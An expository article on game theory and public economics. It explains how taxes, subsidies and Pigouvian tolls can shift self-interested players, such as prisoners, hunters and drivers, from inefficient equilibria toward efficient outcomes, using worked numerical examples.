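# Taxes and subsidies as ways to move self-interested players out of inefficient equilibria

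## Inefficient equilibria and the payments that can change them

People who each do what is best for themselves can end up with a result that is worse for all of them than another they could have reached. Two shops that keep undercutting each other, for example, may both earn less than if neither had cut prices. Game theorists call such an outcome an inefficient equilibrium. It is an equilibrium because nobody gains by changing course alone, and inefficient because the players' total gains are smaller than they could be. An outside authority can sometimes change the outcome without giving orders, by taxing choices that harm others or subsidizing choices that help them. Game theory and public economics both study how large these taxes and subsidies must be and when they fail.

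*The Economics of Welfare*, by the English economist Arthur Pigou, is the classic statement of the idea of taxing harm to others. The book, published in 1920, revised his *Wealth and Welfare* of 1912, according to the HET Website, an online history of economic thought. In the fourth edition, Pigou names "bounties and taxes" as the state's most obvious tools against harm to people outside a bargain. He gives the example of the special taxes that most countries put on alcohol.

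### Games, payoffs and the prisoner's dilemma

In game theory, a game has players, a set of strategies for each player to choose from, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. The two shops are playing a game in which the strategies are prices and the payoff is profit, which depends on both shops' prices. Payoffs can also be costs, such as minutes spent in traffic, which players want to keep low.

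The best-known game is the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) opens with two bank robbers held in separate cells, where a prosecutor makes each the same offer. If one confesses and the other keeps silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole. If both keep silent, both get token sentences on a firearms charge. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation ran an experiment on a game with this structure in early 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker made up the prison story to explain it to psychologists at Stanford.

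Keeping silent counts as cooperating with the accomplice, and confessing counts as defecting. In the table below, higher numbers are better, and player A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A does better by defecting in both cases, so defecting is a dominant strategy, meaning one that is at least as good as every alternative whatever the others do, and sometimes better. The same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 each, though each would have got 3 if both had cooperated.

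A Nash equilibrium, which takes its name from the mathematician John Nash, is a combination of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own choice. Write $x_i$ for player $i$'s choice, $x_{-i}$ for everybody else's choices and $U_i$ for player $i$'s payoff. The combination $x$ is a Nash equilibrium when no player $i$ has an alternative $y_i$ that would pay more while the others stay put:

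$$U_i(y_i, x_{-i}) \le U_i(x_i, x_{-i})$$

A dominant strategy must pass this test against everything the other players might do, while an equilibrium strategy must pass it only against what they actually do. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium in the table above, because either player gains 2 by defecting from 3, 3, and the lone cooperator at 0, 5 gains 1 by defecting too.

Predicting that players will reach a Nash equilibrium assumes that each of them correctly guesses what the others will do. Predicting that they will play a dominant strategy assumes only that they know their own payoffs and do not pick an option that is never better and sometimes worse than another. *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011) studies an outsider who can influence a game only by promising money, and it uses the second assumption because it is weaker.

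They also assume that one monetary unit can express every player's payoffs, which is a stronger assumption than it looks. In the simplest form of the prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs only rank the four outcomes, and any numbers in the right order will do. A ranking is enough to predict defection, but not to calculate how large a fine would stop it. That calculation requires the gap between payoffs of 5 and 3 to represent an amount of money, and about the same amount for each player.

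### The stag hunt

Jean-Jacques Rousseau described hunters who need one another to catch a stag, though any of them may run off after a passing hare. In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) assigns payoffs to a version with two hunters. A hunter who goes after hare gets 3 whatever the other does. If both go after the stag, they get 4 each, but a hunter who tries it alone gets nothing.

| Stag hunt | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
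|---|---|---|
| A hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A hunts hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Stag is the better choice against a stag hunter and hare is better against a hare hunter, so neither strategy is dominant. The game has two equilibria in which the players do not randomize, one good and one bad. A hunter who thinks the other will hunt stag with probability $p$ expects $4p$ from hunting stag and 3 from hunting hare, and should hunt stag only if $p$ is above three quarters. A hunter who has no idea what the other will do, and puts $p$ at one half, hunts hare.

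Larger groups make the trust problem much harder. Skyrms borrows David Hume's example of a meadow that two neighbours can easily agree to drain but a thousand cannot. If catching a stag takes eleven hunters, the payoffs stay the same and each hunter decides independently, then hunting stag is worth the risk only for a hunter who is more than 97 percent sure that each of the other ten will do the same.

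Hare hunters can therefore stay hare hunters for a long time even though all of them would prefer the other equilibrium. Skyrms considers a population whose members meet at random and gradually take up whatever pays best. When nearly everyone hunts hare, hare pays best, so the population returns to hunting only hare. Even with small random changes of strategy, it spends almost all its time hunting hare in the long run. This result depends on random meetings. If individuals can learn whom to hunt with, and do so faster than they change strategy, stag hunters find each other, prosper and attract imitators. Skyrms also notes experiments in which people hunt stag despite the risk.

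In the prisoner's dilemma the good outcome is not an equilibrium, because each side has a reason to break an agreement to cooperate. In the stag hunt the good outcome is an equilibrium, since a hunter who switches to hare drops from 4 to 3, but the players lack a way to reach it. A tax on defection of more than 2 makes cooperation dominant in the prisoner's dilemma, while a small tax on hare hunting does not eliminate the all-hare equilibrium in the stag hunt.

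It is not always obvious whether people are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, and Skyrms shows that repetition can turn the first into the second. Suppose that after each round of the prisoner's dilemma above there is a 60 percent chance of another. Each player either always defects or cooperates until the other defects and then defects for good. Two conditional cooperators expect 7.5 each over the whole run, while a constant defector playing against one expects 6.5, so mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium. Two constant defectors expect 2.5 each, and one who switched alone would expect 1.5, so mutual defection is also an equilibrium and the repeated game is a stag hunt.

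### Harm to others and the size of the loss

The prisoner's dilemma involves an external harm, a loss that one player's choice causes to others. When A defects against a cooperating B, A gains 2 and B loses 3. When A defects against a defecting B, A gains 1 and B loses 4. A considers only its own gain. Pigou gives everyday examples: a landowner preserves game and the rabbits overrun the neighbour's fields, or motor cars wear out roads for everyone. He also lists external benefits, such as a lamp at a private door that also lights the street, and these are the natural case for a subsidy. In the stag hunt, the harm depends on what the other player is doing. A hunter who deserts a stag hunter makes that partner lose 4, while a hare hunter does no harm to a partner who also hunts hare.

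The social cost of an outcome is the sum of all players' costs. The efficient outcome has the lowest social cost or, where payoffs are gains, the highest total payoff. In a prisoner's dilemma from *Introduction to the Inefficiency of Equilibria* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2007), each player bears a cost of 4 in equilibrium but would bear 2 if both cooperated, so the social cost is 8 when it could be 4. These totals normally leave out taxes and subsidies because they transfer money without using it up, as when a driver pays a toll to the road authority.

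The price of anarchy is the social cost of the worst equilibrium divided by that of the efficient outcome. It is 8/4 = 2 in the example just given, and a value of 1 would mean that even the worst equilibrium is efficient. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proposed this ratio in *Worst-case Equilibria* for users who share a set of network links.

In a standard example that goes back to Pigou, two roads join the same towns. One always takes an hour, and the other takes $x$ hours when a fraction $x$ of the drivers use it. The second road is never slower, so everybody takes it and spends an hour. If the drivers split evenly, half would need an hour and the other half thirty minutes, for an average of three quarters of an hour. The price of anarchy is 1/(3/4) = 4/3. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, proved that 4/3 is the worst possible value on any road network if travel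 times rise linearly with traffic. Without that restriction, there is no upper limit.

Half of the drivers in this example gain nothing from the efficient split, though they are no worse off. In other games, an efficient outcome can leave some players with higher costs, because efficiency here means only that the total cost is as low as possible.

When a game has several equilibria, judging it by the worst one may overstate its inefficiency. The price of stability is the same ratio for the best equilibrium. Roughgarden and Tardos describe $k$ players who need a connection between the same two points and split the cost of whichever link they share. One link costs $k$ and the other costs slightly more than 1. If everyone uses the expensive link, each pays 1. A player who switched alone would pay the full cost of the cheap link, which is slightly more, so no one switches. The price of anarchy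 is therefore about $k$, but the price of stability is 1 because sharing the cheap link is also an equilibrium. The stag hunt has the same pattern, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma the two ratios are equal because there is only one equilibrium.

In games with gains instead of costs, the ratios are at most 1. The total payoff in the prisoner's dilemma table is 2 in equilibrium against a possible 6, a ratio of one third. In the stag hunt, the total is 6 in the worst equilibrium and 8 in the best, out of a possible 8. Adding 1 to every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma would not change anyone's choice, but it would raise the ratio from one third to one half. The ratios are therefore informative when payoffs have a natural zero, as hours of travel do, and much less informative when the numbers were chosen for illustration.

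### What the planner must see, enforce and promise

The planner is the outside party that sets taxes or payments, such as a government, a road authority or the operator of a computer network. Monderer and Tennenholtz call it an interested party. Often the planner cannot simply order everyone to take the efficient action. Roughgarden and Tardos begin their study of routing by observing that regulating traffic directly may be expensive or impossible. Adding capacity does not always help either. In Braess's paradox, which they also discuss, a new road that takes no time to drive leads all drivers onto the same congested stretches, and everyone's trip lengthens from one and a half hours to two.

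A planner can tax or subsidize a choice only if it can observe that choice. A toll, for example, requires a record of who used the road. Monderer and Tennenholtz assume that their interested party observes every player's action, so it can make one player's payment depend on what the others did as well. Many planners observe less. A town that measures only the smoke in its air cannot tell which chimney it came from, and a village that sees no stag come home cannot tell whether one hunter or both deserted. Such a planner can still reward or charge everybody according to the outcome, but it cannot single out the player responsible. Randomized choices add another difficulty, because an observer sees the action but not the probabilities behind it. Monderer and Tennenholtz mention an exception, the administrator of a computer system who can read the programs that users submit, including any instructions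 to randomize.

A tax is a payment that a player must make for choosing a given strategy, so the planner needs the power to force players to pay. Governments have this power, but most private parties do not. A subsidy is a payment from the planner's own budget to a player who chooses a given strategy or reaches a given outcome. It requires no coercion, but the planner must have the money and players must believe they will be paid. Monderer and Tennenholtz's interested party can rely only on this credibility, because it cannot charge players, ban strategies or change the rules.

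A tax and a subsidy can change players' choices in the same way but affect the planner's budget very differently. In the prisoner's dilemma table, a tax of 2.5 on defecting and a subsidy of 2.5 for cooperating each make cooperation dominant. The tax then collects nothing because nobody defects, while the subsidy costs the planner 5. A planner whom players trust can sometimes spend less on subsidies by using an off-path promise, which is a promise to pay for an outcome that does not occur if the promise works.

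Taxes that reduce an activity without ending it, as most road tolls do, raise revenue. The planner can refund this money, but the refund must not depend on what each player chose, or it would undo part of the tax. *Instability and Efficiency of Non-cooperative Games* (2024) describes a different scheme, in which the planner taxes a share of every player's payoff and returns the money by a rule designed to influence their choices. In one example, a tax of about 1 percent raises the game's efficiency from 2 percent to 51 percent, and a tax of about 2 percent raises it to 100 percent. Efficiency rises in jumps, so setting the rate slightly below a threshold forfeits most of the gain.

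Players can also pay one another without a planner. *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (2026) studies games in which all payments stay among the players and sum to zero. These payments require no budget or tax collector, but the players must arrange them themselves.

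## How a tax on a strategy changes the equilibria of a game

A tax changes what people do only if it changes which choice gives them the highest payoff. Suppose a planner charges each player in the prisoner's dilemma $t$ for defecting, whatever the other player does. The payoff from defecting is then $5-t$ against a cooperator and $1-t$ against a defector, while the payoffs from cooperating stay at 3 and 0.

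### A rising tax on defection

A tax of 0.5 is too small to change anyone's choice.

| Tax of 0.5 | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4.5 |
| A defects | 4.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

With a tax of 0.5 on defecting, defecting still gives a higher payoff than cooperating, 4.5 rather than 3 against a cooperator and 0.5 rather than 0 against a defector. Both players therefore keep defecting, and each gets 0.5 instead of 1. Any tax below 1 leaves their choices unchanged, but they lose more as the tax rises.

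Once the tax passes 1, defecting against a defector no longer pays.

| Tax of 1.5 | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 3.5 |
| A defects | 3.5, 0 | −0.5, −0.5 |

With the tax, defecting is still better against a cooperator, but cooperating is now better against a defector, so neither strategy is dominant. The game has two equilibria in which the players do not randomize, each with one defector. This pattern is called chicken, or the snowdrift game. Before the tax is subtracted, the players' payoffs in either equilibrium add up to 5, compared with 2 when both defect and 6 when both cooperate. The cooperator gets none of the 5, though, and is worse off than without the tax. Each player would rather be the defector, and the tax does not determine which one will be.

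The game also has an equilibrium in which both players randomize. If the other player cooperates with probability $p$, the expected payoff is $3p$ from cooperating and $(5-t)p + (1-t)(1-p)$ from defecting. These are equal when $p = t-1$, so at a tax of 1.5 each player cooperates half the time.

The same number comes up in large populations. Helbing and Lozano (2009), in *On Phase Transitions to Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, study populations whose members keep meeting one another, and in which strategies that pay more than average spread. With the payoffs used here, their equation for the share $p$ of cooperators becomes

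$$\text{rate of change of } p = p(1-p)(t-1-p)$$

Below a tax of 1, the last bracket is always negative, so cooperation dies out. Between 1 and 2, the share of cooperators moves toward $t-1$ from any mixed starting point, so it settles at 20 percent when the tax is 1.2 and at 80 percent when it is 1.8. The share can therefore rise smoothly with the tax, and players don't have to agree on who defects.

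Above 2, defecting no longer pays against a cooperator either.

| Tax of 2.5 | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 2.5 |
| A defects | 2.5, 0 | −1.5, −1.5 |

Cooperation is now dominant, and mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. At a tax of exactly 2, a player who faces a cooperator is indifferent, and the two outcomes with one defector are still equilibria alongside mutual cooperation. The tax must therefore be at least slightly above 2 to make mutual cooperation the only equilibrium.

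### The threshold in other games

The thresholds of 1 and 2 are the gains from defecting in the untaxed game, 1 against a defector and 2 against a cooperator. To make cooperation dominant, the tax must exceed the gain from deviating against every choice the other player may make. In general, let $c$ be the choice that the planner wants from player $i$ and $d$ the taxed alternative. The condition is

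$$t > U_i(d, x_{-i}) - U_i(c, x_{-i}) \quad \text{for every } x_{-i}$$

where $x_{-i}$ again stands for everybody else's choices. If there are several alternatives to $c$, each needs its own tax and may have its own threshold. If the players' payoffs differ, a uniform tax must exceed the highest threshold among them.

A planner could instead require only that mutual cooperation be an equilibrium. The tax then has to cover only the gain from defecting against a cooperator. In this game that gain is 2, which is larger than the gain from defecting against a defector, so the weaker requirement doesn't allow a smaller tax. But suppose mutual cooperation paid 4 each and mutual defection 2 each, with the other payoffs unchanged. The gain from defecting would be 1 against a cooperator and 2 against a defector. A tax of 1.5 would make mutual cooperation an equilibrium, but mutual defection would remain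 one too, making the game a stag hunt.

As a tax on defecting rises, the game becomes chicken before cooperation becomes dominant if players gain more by defecting against cooperators than against defectors. If the reverse is true, it becomes a stag hunt. Some games have no middle stage. If cooperating always costs the cooperator the same amount and benefits only the partner, a tax just above that cost takes the game straight from dominant defection to dominant cooperation.

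### Only payoff differences matter

A player comparing two choices cares about the difference between their payoffs, so raising both payoffs by the same amount doesn't affect the decision. Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010), in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, build a theory of games on this fact. For pairs of outcomes that differ only in one player's choice, they record how much that player gains by moving from one to the other. These gains determine all the equilibria, including the randomized ones, so two games with the same gains have the same equilibria even if the players' payoffs are much higher in one than in the other.

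The sum that drops out may depend on what the other players do, as long as it does not depend on the player's own choice. Write it as $g_i(x_{-i})$ and add it to player $i$'s payoff:

$$U_i'(x_i, x_{-i}) = U_i(x_i, x_{-i}) + g_i(x_{-i})$$

When player $i$ considers switching from $x_i$ to $y_i$, the term $g_i(x_{-i})$ is the same in both payoffs and cancels. The old and new games therefore have the same equilibria.

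The planner can therefore refund a tax without weakening it by giving each player the tax that the other one pays. What A receives depends only on B's choice, so the thresholds stay at 1 and 2. At a tax of 1.5 with one defector, the defector still keeps 3.5, but the cooperator now gets 1.5 instead of nothing, which is more than either player got in the untaxed equilibrium.

Such sums can still change how efficient an equilibrium is. Suppose the planner charges each player 4 whenever the other one cooperates. Mutual cooperation then gives each player −1, a lone defector gets 1, a lone cooperator gets 0, and mutual defection still gives each player 1. Each player gains as much by defecting as before, so both still defect, but neither could do better in any other outcome. Candogan and colleagues prove that for any game with equilibria in which nobody randomizes, some set of sums like these makes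 those equilibria exactly the outcomes where no player's payoff can be raised without lowering another's. The players gain nothing, because the planner has only made the alternatives worse.

Multiplying all of a player's payoffs by the same positive number also leaves the equilibria unchanged, because every difference between payoffs scales by that number. Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, considered rules that change each payoff separately. The only such rules that preserve the equilibria of every game are those that rescale payoffs in this way, add sums that do not depend on the player's own choice, or do both. Other rules may still preserve the equilibria of a particular game, as the tax of 0.5 did.

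### A subsidy of the same size

Now suppose the planner pays each player 2.5 for cooperating and charges nothing for defecting.

| Subsidy of 2.5 | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 5.5, 5.5 | 2.5, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 2.5 | 1, 1 |

A subsidy of $s$ on cooperation is equivalent to giving each player $s$ unconditionally and taxing defection by $s$. With a subsidy of 2.5, for example, every payoff is exactly 2.5 higher than with a tax of 2.5. The unconditional payment doesn't affect the players' choices, so the thresholds are again 1 and 2. The planner, however, has to pay cooperators instead of collecting money from defectors.

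A tax of $t$ on defection and a subsidy of $s$ on cooperation together have the same effect on the equilibria as a single tax of $t+s$ on defection. For example, a tax of 1.5 with a subsidy of 1 is equivalent to a tax or a subsidy of 2.5 alone. If players have three or more strategies, a subsidy on one of them is equivalent to an equal tax on each of the others.

Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2017), in *Carrots vs. Sticks*, call this the incentive equivalence result. Someone who can do a job at an effort worth $99 will do it for a reward of $100 or to avoid a fine of $100. They show that the equivalence also holds when enforcement is imperfect. If the planner checks only a fraction $q$ of all choices, wrongly classes a share $\varepsilon_1$ of the cooperators it checks as defectors and a share $\varepsilon_2$ of the defectors as cooperators, then either instrument must exceed

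$$\frac{\text{gain from defecting}}{q(1-\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_2)}$$

In the prisoner's dilemma, checking only half of all choices, without error, raises the tax or subsidy needed to make cooperation dominant from 2 to 4. If the checks also mistake one in ten cooperators for defectors and one in ten defectors for cooperators, it rises to 5.

### What the equivalence assumes

The equivalence of taxes and subsidies assumes that players cannot leave the game, that they respond as strongly to a loss as to an equal gain, and that they all value money alike. When these assumptions fail, a tax and a subsidy of the same size can lead to quite different results.

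An amount that a player pays or receives whatever they choose doesn't affect choices within the game, but it can affect whether they play at all. Suppose each player could stay out and get 0.5. Without a tax or subsidy, both would play, defect and get 1. Neither a tax of 0.8 on defecting nor a subsidy of 0.8 for cooperating would stop them from defecting. The tax would leave them with 0.2, so they would stay out, while under the subsidy they would still get 1 and play. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest point out that subsidies attract people to an activity and taxes drive them away, which can be good or bad depending on whether the activity helps or harms others. One remedy is for the planner to charge everyone a fixed entry fee and pay the subsidy out of it as a rebate.

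Models in which people may opt out do not consistently favor rewards or punishments. *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation* (2021) compares rewarding players who keep a voluntary commitment to cooperate with punishing those who break it. When both had the same, large enough budget per head, rewards led to more cooperation. In *The evolution of cooperation through institutional incentives and optional participation* (2013), players can contribute to a shared good, defect or stay out. The option to stay out helps punishment and can free a population that would otherwise remain stuck in defection. When combined with rewards, it can make the way the population evolves more complicated.

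An extra $100 usually matters less to people as they get richer, so losing $100 changes a person's welfare more than gaining $100 does. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest add that repeated rewards may make people so well off that further ones stop working. A fine cannot take more than a person has. When the planner checks only some choices, a person who complies under a tax avoids all risk, whereas a person who complies under a subsidy makes the effort and may get nothing for it. People who dislike risk therefore respond more strongly to taxes, and people who enjoy it respond more strongly to subsidies.

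When players value money differently, a tax and a subsidy can still match. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cares half as much about money needs either a tax above 4 or a subsidy above 4 to cooperate. But with such players, the two have different effects if the planner converts a tax into a subsidy by rescaling costs. *The Effectiveness of Subsidies and Tolls in Congestion Games* (Ferguson, Brown and Marden, 2021) studies drivers on a road network. This is a congestion game, in which players choose among shared resources whose cost depends on how many use them. The paper turns tolls into subsidies by shrinking every driver's total cost, in time and money together, by the same factor. If all drivers value money alike, they spread over the roads in the same way as before.

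In one example, some drivers choose between a direct road that slows down with traffic and a detour that always takes, say, an hour. If these drivers care about money as much as the planner assumed, a toll and a matching subsidy both send 58 percent of them down the direct road, which is efficient. The subsidy pays those who take the detour the equivalent of 40 minutes. If the drivers care about money twice as much as assumed, the payment is worth 80 minutes to them, which is more than the detour takes, so they all take the detour. Under the toll, 45 percent still use the direct road. A second group of drivers cares about money half as much as the planner assumed. With both groups, total travel time across the network is about 4 percent above the minimum under the toll and about 30 percent above it under the subsidy.

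### Taxes on choices, outcomes and incomes

The tax on defection depends only on what the player does. A planner who observes everybody's choices can also tax an outcome, meaning a combination of choices. In the prisoner's dilemma, a tax of 2.5 on a lone defector and 1.5 on each of two defectors makes cooperation dominant, because each tax exceeds the gain from defecting in that case. If the planner taxes only lone defectors, mutual defection remains an equilibrium. If the planner taxes only mutual defection, a player facing a cooperator still gains by defecting, however large the tax is, so mutual cooperation never becomes an equilibrium.

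A planner who can see that someone defected, but not who, may have to fine both players. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium however large the fine is, because when B defects, A pays the fine either way and still gets 1 more by defecting. A fine above 2 does make mutual cooperation an equilibrium too, because it exceeds what a player gains by defecting against a cooperator.

Taxes can also depend on what happened earlier. *Incentive Engineering for Concurrent Games* (Hyland, Gutierrez and Wooldridge, 2023) models agents that act together over an endless series of rounds, with taxes on combinations of actions, and proves that taxes that vary with the history of play can achieve more than fixed taxes. Each agent puts its goal ahead of keeping its costs low, which limits what either kind of tax can do. In one example, two robots' first priority is never to crash into each other, so no tax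 could make either of them prefer a crash.

An income tax depends on a player's payoff and not directly on their choice of strategy. On its own, a proportional income tax leaves the equilibria unchanged because it only rescales payoffs. If the government takes and keeps half of every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma, defecting yields 2.5 instead of 1.5 against a cooperator and 0.5 instead of 0 against a defector, so both players still defect. The tax influences choices once the government redistributes the revenue. Gao (2017), in *Achieving an Efficient and Fair Equilibrium Through Taxation*, divides each player's tax equally among the others, which gives everyone a stake in everyone else's income, and a suitable rate makes the efficient outcome an equilibrium.

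Income is often easier to observe than behavior, since people must report what they earn but not everything they do. *Instability and Efficiency of Non-cooperative Games* therefore compares schemes that depend only on payoffs with schemes that can also depend on choices. If the planner can only reward players, both kinds improve efficiency equally. If the planner can also punish them, schemes that depend on choices can generally improve efficiency more.

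## Setting the tax at the harm done to others

In the prisoner's dilemma, taxing defection at 10 instead of 2.5 does no harm, because everyone cooperates either way and nobody pays the tax. A road toll, however, can be too high as well as too low, because a busy road usually works best with some of the drivers on it but not all of them. The standard rule is to set a Pigouvian tax, which equals the external harm done by one more unit of the taxed activity. On a road, that harm is the time everyone else loses when one more driver joins.

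### From delay to toll

Suppose there are so many drivers that no single one noticeably changes the traffic. When the traffic on a road is $x$, each driver on it needs $l(x)$ hours, and together they spend $x\,l(x)$ hours. If traffic rises slightly, the total rises by

$$\frac{d}{dx}\big(x\,l(x)\big) = l(x) + x\,l'(x)$$

for each added driver. The term $l(x)$ is the newcomer's own travel time. The derivative $l'(x)$ is the slowdown that the newcomer causes each driver already on the road, and $x\,l'(x)$ adds this up over all of them. A driver looking for the quickest route considers only $l(x)$. The toll should therefore be $x\,l'(x)$, in money worth that much time.

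If 2,000 drivers share a road and one more car slows each of them by a tenth of a second, together they lose 200 seconds. If their time is worth $18 an hour, the toll should be $1. Economists also call this a marginal cost tax, because the driver's own delay and the toll together equal the marginal cost, the amount that one more driver adds to the total cost.

### Why the toll minimizes total delay

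In equilibrium, drivers between the same two places use only the routes with the lowest delay plus toll. With a toll of $x\,l'(x)$ on every road, a route's delay plus toll equals what one more driver on that route would add to total delay. One more driver would therefore add the same amount on every route in use, and at least as much on any unused route, so moving a few drivers from one route to another cannot reduce total delay.

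That rules out small improvements but not large ones. To rule out large ones, the argument also requires $x\,l(x)$ to be convex, meaning that a road's marginal cost never falls as traffic grows. Then each further driver who switches routes raises the marginal cost of the new route and lowers that of the old one, so if moving a few drivers doesn't help, moving many helps even less. The condition holds for any delay that rises in proportion to traffic or faster.

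Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten (1955), in *Studies in the Economics of Transportation*, worked out this theory for the RAND Corporation, and Yale University Press published the study as a book in 1956. According to Boyce and Nagurney, in *In Memoriam*, they formulated an optimization problem whose solution is the traffic that arises when all drivers follow the shortest routes. The quantity that selfish drivers minimize in this problem, without intending to, is the sum over all roads of

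$$\int_0^x l(t)\,dt$$

A small group that moves to a quicker route lowers this sum by the time it saves, so the sum stops falling exactly when nobody can find a quicker route. Total delay is a different sum, that of $x\,l(x)$ over all roads, which is why selfish drivers usually miss the efficient outcome. Now add the toll to the delay:

$$\int_0^x \big(l(t) + t\,l'(t)\big)\,dt = x\,l(x)$$

With the toll, the quantity that drivers minimize is total delay itself.

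To apply the rule, the planner can either charge $x\,l'(x)$, which varies with the current traffic $x$, or calculate the efficient traffic $x^*$ in advance and charge a constant $x^*\,l'(x^*)$. Roughgarden (2007) notes in *Routing Games* that with these constant tolls the efficient traffic is an equilibrium even when $x\,l(x)$ is not convex. In this model, which has many small drivers, all equilibria under constant tolls have the same total delay, so none is worse than the efficient one. The model takes the number of trips as given and assumes that everyone values time equally.

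### Pigou's two roads

In Pigou's example, the slow road always takes an hour and the fast road takes $x$ hours, where $x$ is the share of drivers on it. Without a toll everyone takes the fast road, at a social cost of 1. Total delay as a function of $x$ is

$$x \cdot x + (1-x)\cdot 1 = x^2 - x + 1$$

Its derivative, $2x - 1$, is zero at $x = 1/2$, where the total is 3/4. On the fast road $l'(x) = 1$, so the external harm is $x$, which is 1/2 at the efficient split. With a toll worth half an hour, a driver on the fast road travels for half an hour and pays the equivalent of another half hour. That equals the hour on the slow road, so nobody has a reason to switch. If more than half the drivers took the fast road, the travel time plus the toll would be worth more than an hour, and some of them would leave it.

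The toll must equal the harm a driver does to others at the efficient level of traffic, not at the level before the toll. With everyone on the fast road, one more driver costs the others a full hour. A constant toll of 1 would make the fast road cost $x + 1$, which is never less than the slow road, so everyone would take the slow road and the social cost would be 1 again. A toll that varies with traffic avoids this mistake because it falls as drivers leave. With a toll of $x$, the fast road costs $2x$, so traffic on it settles at one half, and the planner doesn't need to calculate the efficient split.

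| Constant toll on the fast road, in hours | Share on the fast road | Total delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 0.25 | 75% | 0.8125 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 25% | 0.8125 |
| 1 | 0% | 1 |

Here, a toll that is 50% too low or 50% too high still achieves three quarters of the possible saving.

Tolls matter more on roads that clog suddenly. Suppose the fast road takes $x^{10}$ hours, so there is little delay until nearly everyone uses it. Without a toll, everyone still takes it and needs an hour. In the efficient outcome, 21 percent of drivers take the slow road and the rest need about five and a half minutes. Average travel time falls from an hour to 17 minutes. The toll needed is worth 10/11 of an hour, or about 55 minutes, which is exactly the time a driver saves by taking the fast road instead of the slow one.

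The same rule prevents the delay in Braess's paradox, in which a new road that takes no time to travel lengthens everyone's trip. Each of the two stretches that congest should carry half the drivers, so each gets a toll worth half an hour. At that split, a driver who uses the new road passes through both stretches, travelling for an hour and paying an hour's worth of tolls. Each old route takes an hour and a half and has one toll, for the same total of two hours. Nobody gains by using the new road, so traffic can stay as it was before the road opened.

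These totals leave out the tolls. In Pigou's example, a driver on the fast road still gives up an hour's worth of time and money. *Pricing Networks with Selfish Routing* (Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden, 2003) points out that counting only delay makes sense if the planner can return the money, for example through an equal refund to everyone. Half the drivers pay 1/2, so each driver receives a refund of 1/4 and ends up at 3/4 instead of 1.

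### Drivers who value time differently

A toll worth half an hour to one driver may be worth five minutes to a richer one. The obvious way to extend the rule is to charge drivers different amounts for the same road, but this requires knowing each driver's preferences. Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden (2003), in *Pricing Network Edges for Heterogeneous Selfish Users*, asked whether a single constant toll per road is enough. In their model, driver $a$ minimizes delay plus $\alpha(a)$ times the toll, where $\alpha(a)$ is larger for drivers who care more about money.

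On Pigou's two roads, a single toll is enough. The efficient outcome puts half the drivers on each road, and total delay is the same whichever half takes the fast one. The toll has to move the half who care most about money to the slow road. Everyone on the fast road saves half an hour, so the toll should equal the value of half an hour to the driver with the median value of time.

Suppose that 60 percent of drivers value an hour at $40 and the other 40 percent at $10. The driver in the middle belongs to the $40 group, so the right toll is $20. The $10 group takes the slow road, and the $40 group is indifferent and splits between the roads. If the shares are reversed, the driver in the middle values an hour at $10 and the right toll is $5. A fairly small change in who is driving therefore cuts the toll to a quarter of its original level. Confusing the two cases would add little delay in this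 example. With a toll of $5 in the first case, the whole $40 group and nobody else takes the fast road, and the total delay is 0.76 instead of 0.75. With a toll of $20 in the second case, 40 percent of drivers take the fast road, and the total is again 0.76.

Cole and colleagues prove that suitable constant tolls exist on any road network on which all drivers travel between the same two places, as long as every driver cares at least a little about money. The proof starts from the efficient traffic and a rule for adjusting tolls, and doesn't use marginal costs. The rule raises the toll on each road that carries more than its efficient traffic and lowers it on each road that carries less, keeping every toll between zero and a high cap. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem says that a continuous rule of this kind leaves at least one set of tolls unchanged. At those tolls, either every road carries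 its efficient traffic, or some overused road already charges the cap while some underused road is free.

Most of the proof rules out the second possibility. If the cap is high enough, even the drivers who care least about money would avoid an overused road tolled at the cap and take the free, underused roads instead. So traffic must be efficient on every road. The assumption that everyone cares about money is necessary. If 60 percent of the drivers on Pigou's two roads ignored tolls, at least 60 percent would use the fast road whatever the toll.

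A proof of this kind shows that the tolls exist but not how to find them. When there are finitely many types of drivers and delays are convex, Cole and colleagues find them by linear programming, which optimizes a linear quantity under linear constraints. The planner first computes the efficient traffic, which fixes the delay on every road. The unknowns are the tolls and, for each type of driver, the lowest cost of reaching each junction. For a road from junction $v$ to junction $w$, the cost of reaching $w$ can exceed the cost of reaching $v$ by at most the delay plus $\alpha$ times the toll. One more equation requires the total cost to drivers on their efficient routes to equal the total of their lowest costs of reaching the destination, so that nobody has a cheaper route. Because all these conditions are linear in the unknowns, the planner can also choose, among the tolls that work, the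 set that takes the least money from drivers. Every equilibrium under such tolls is efficient.

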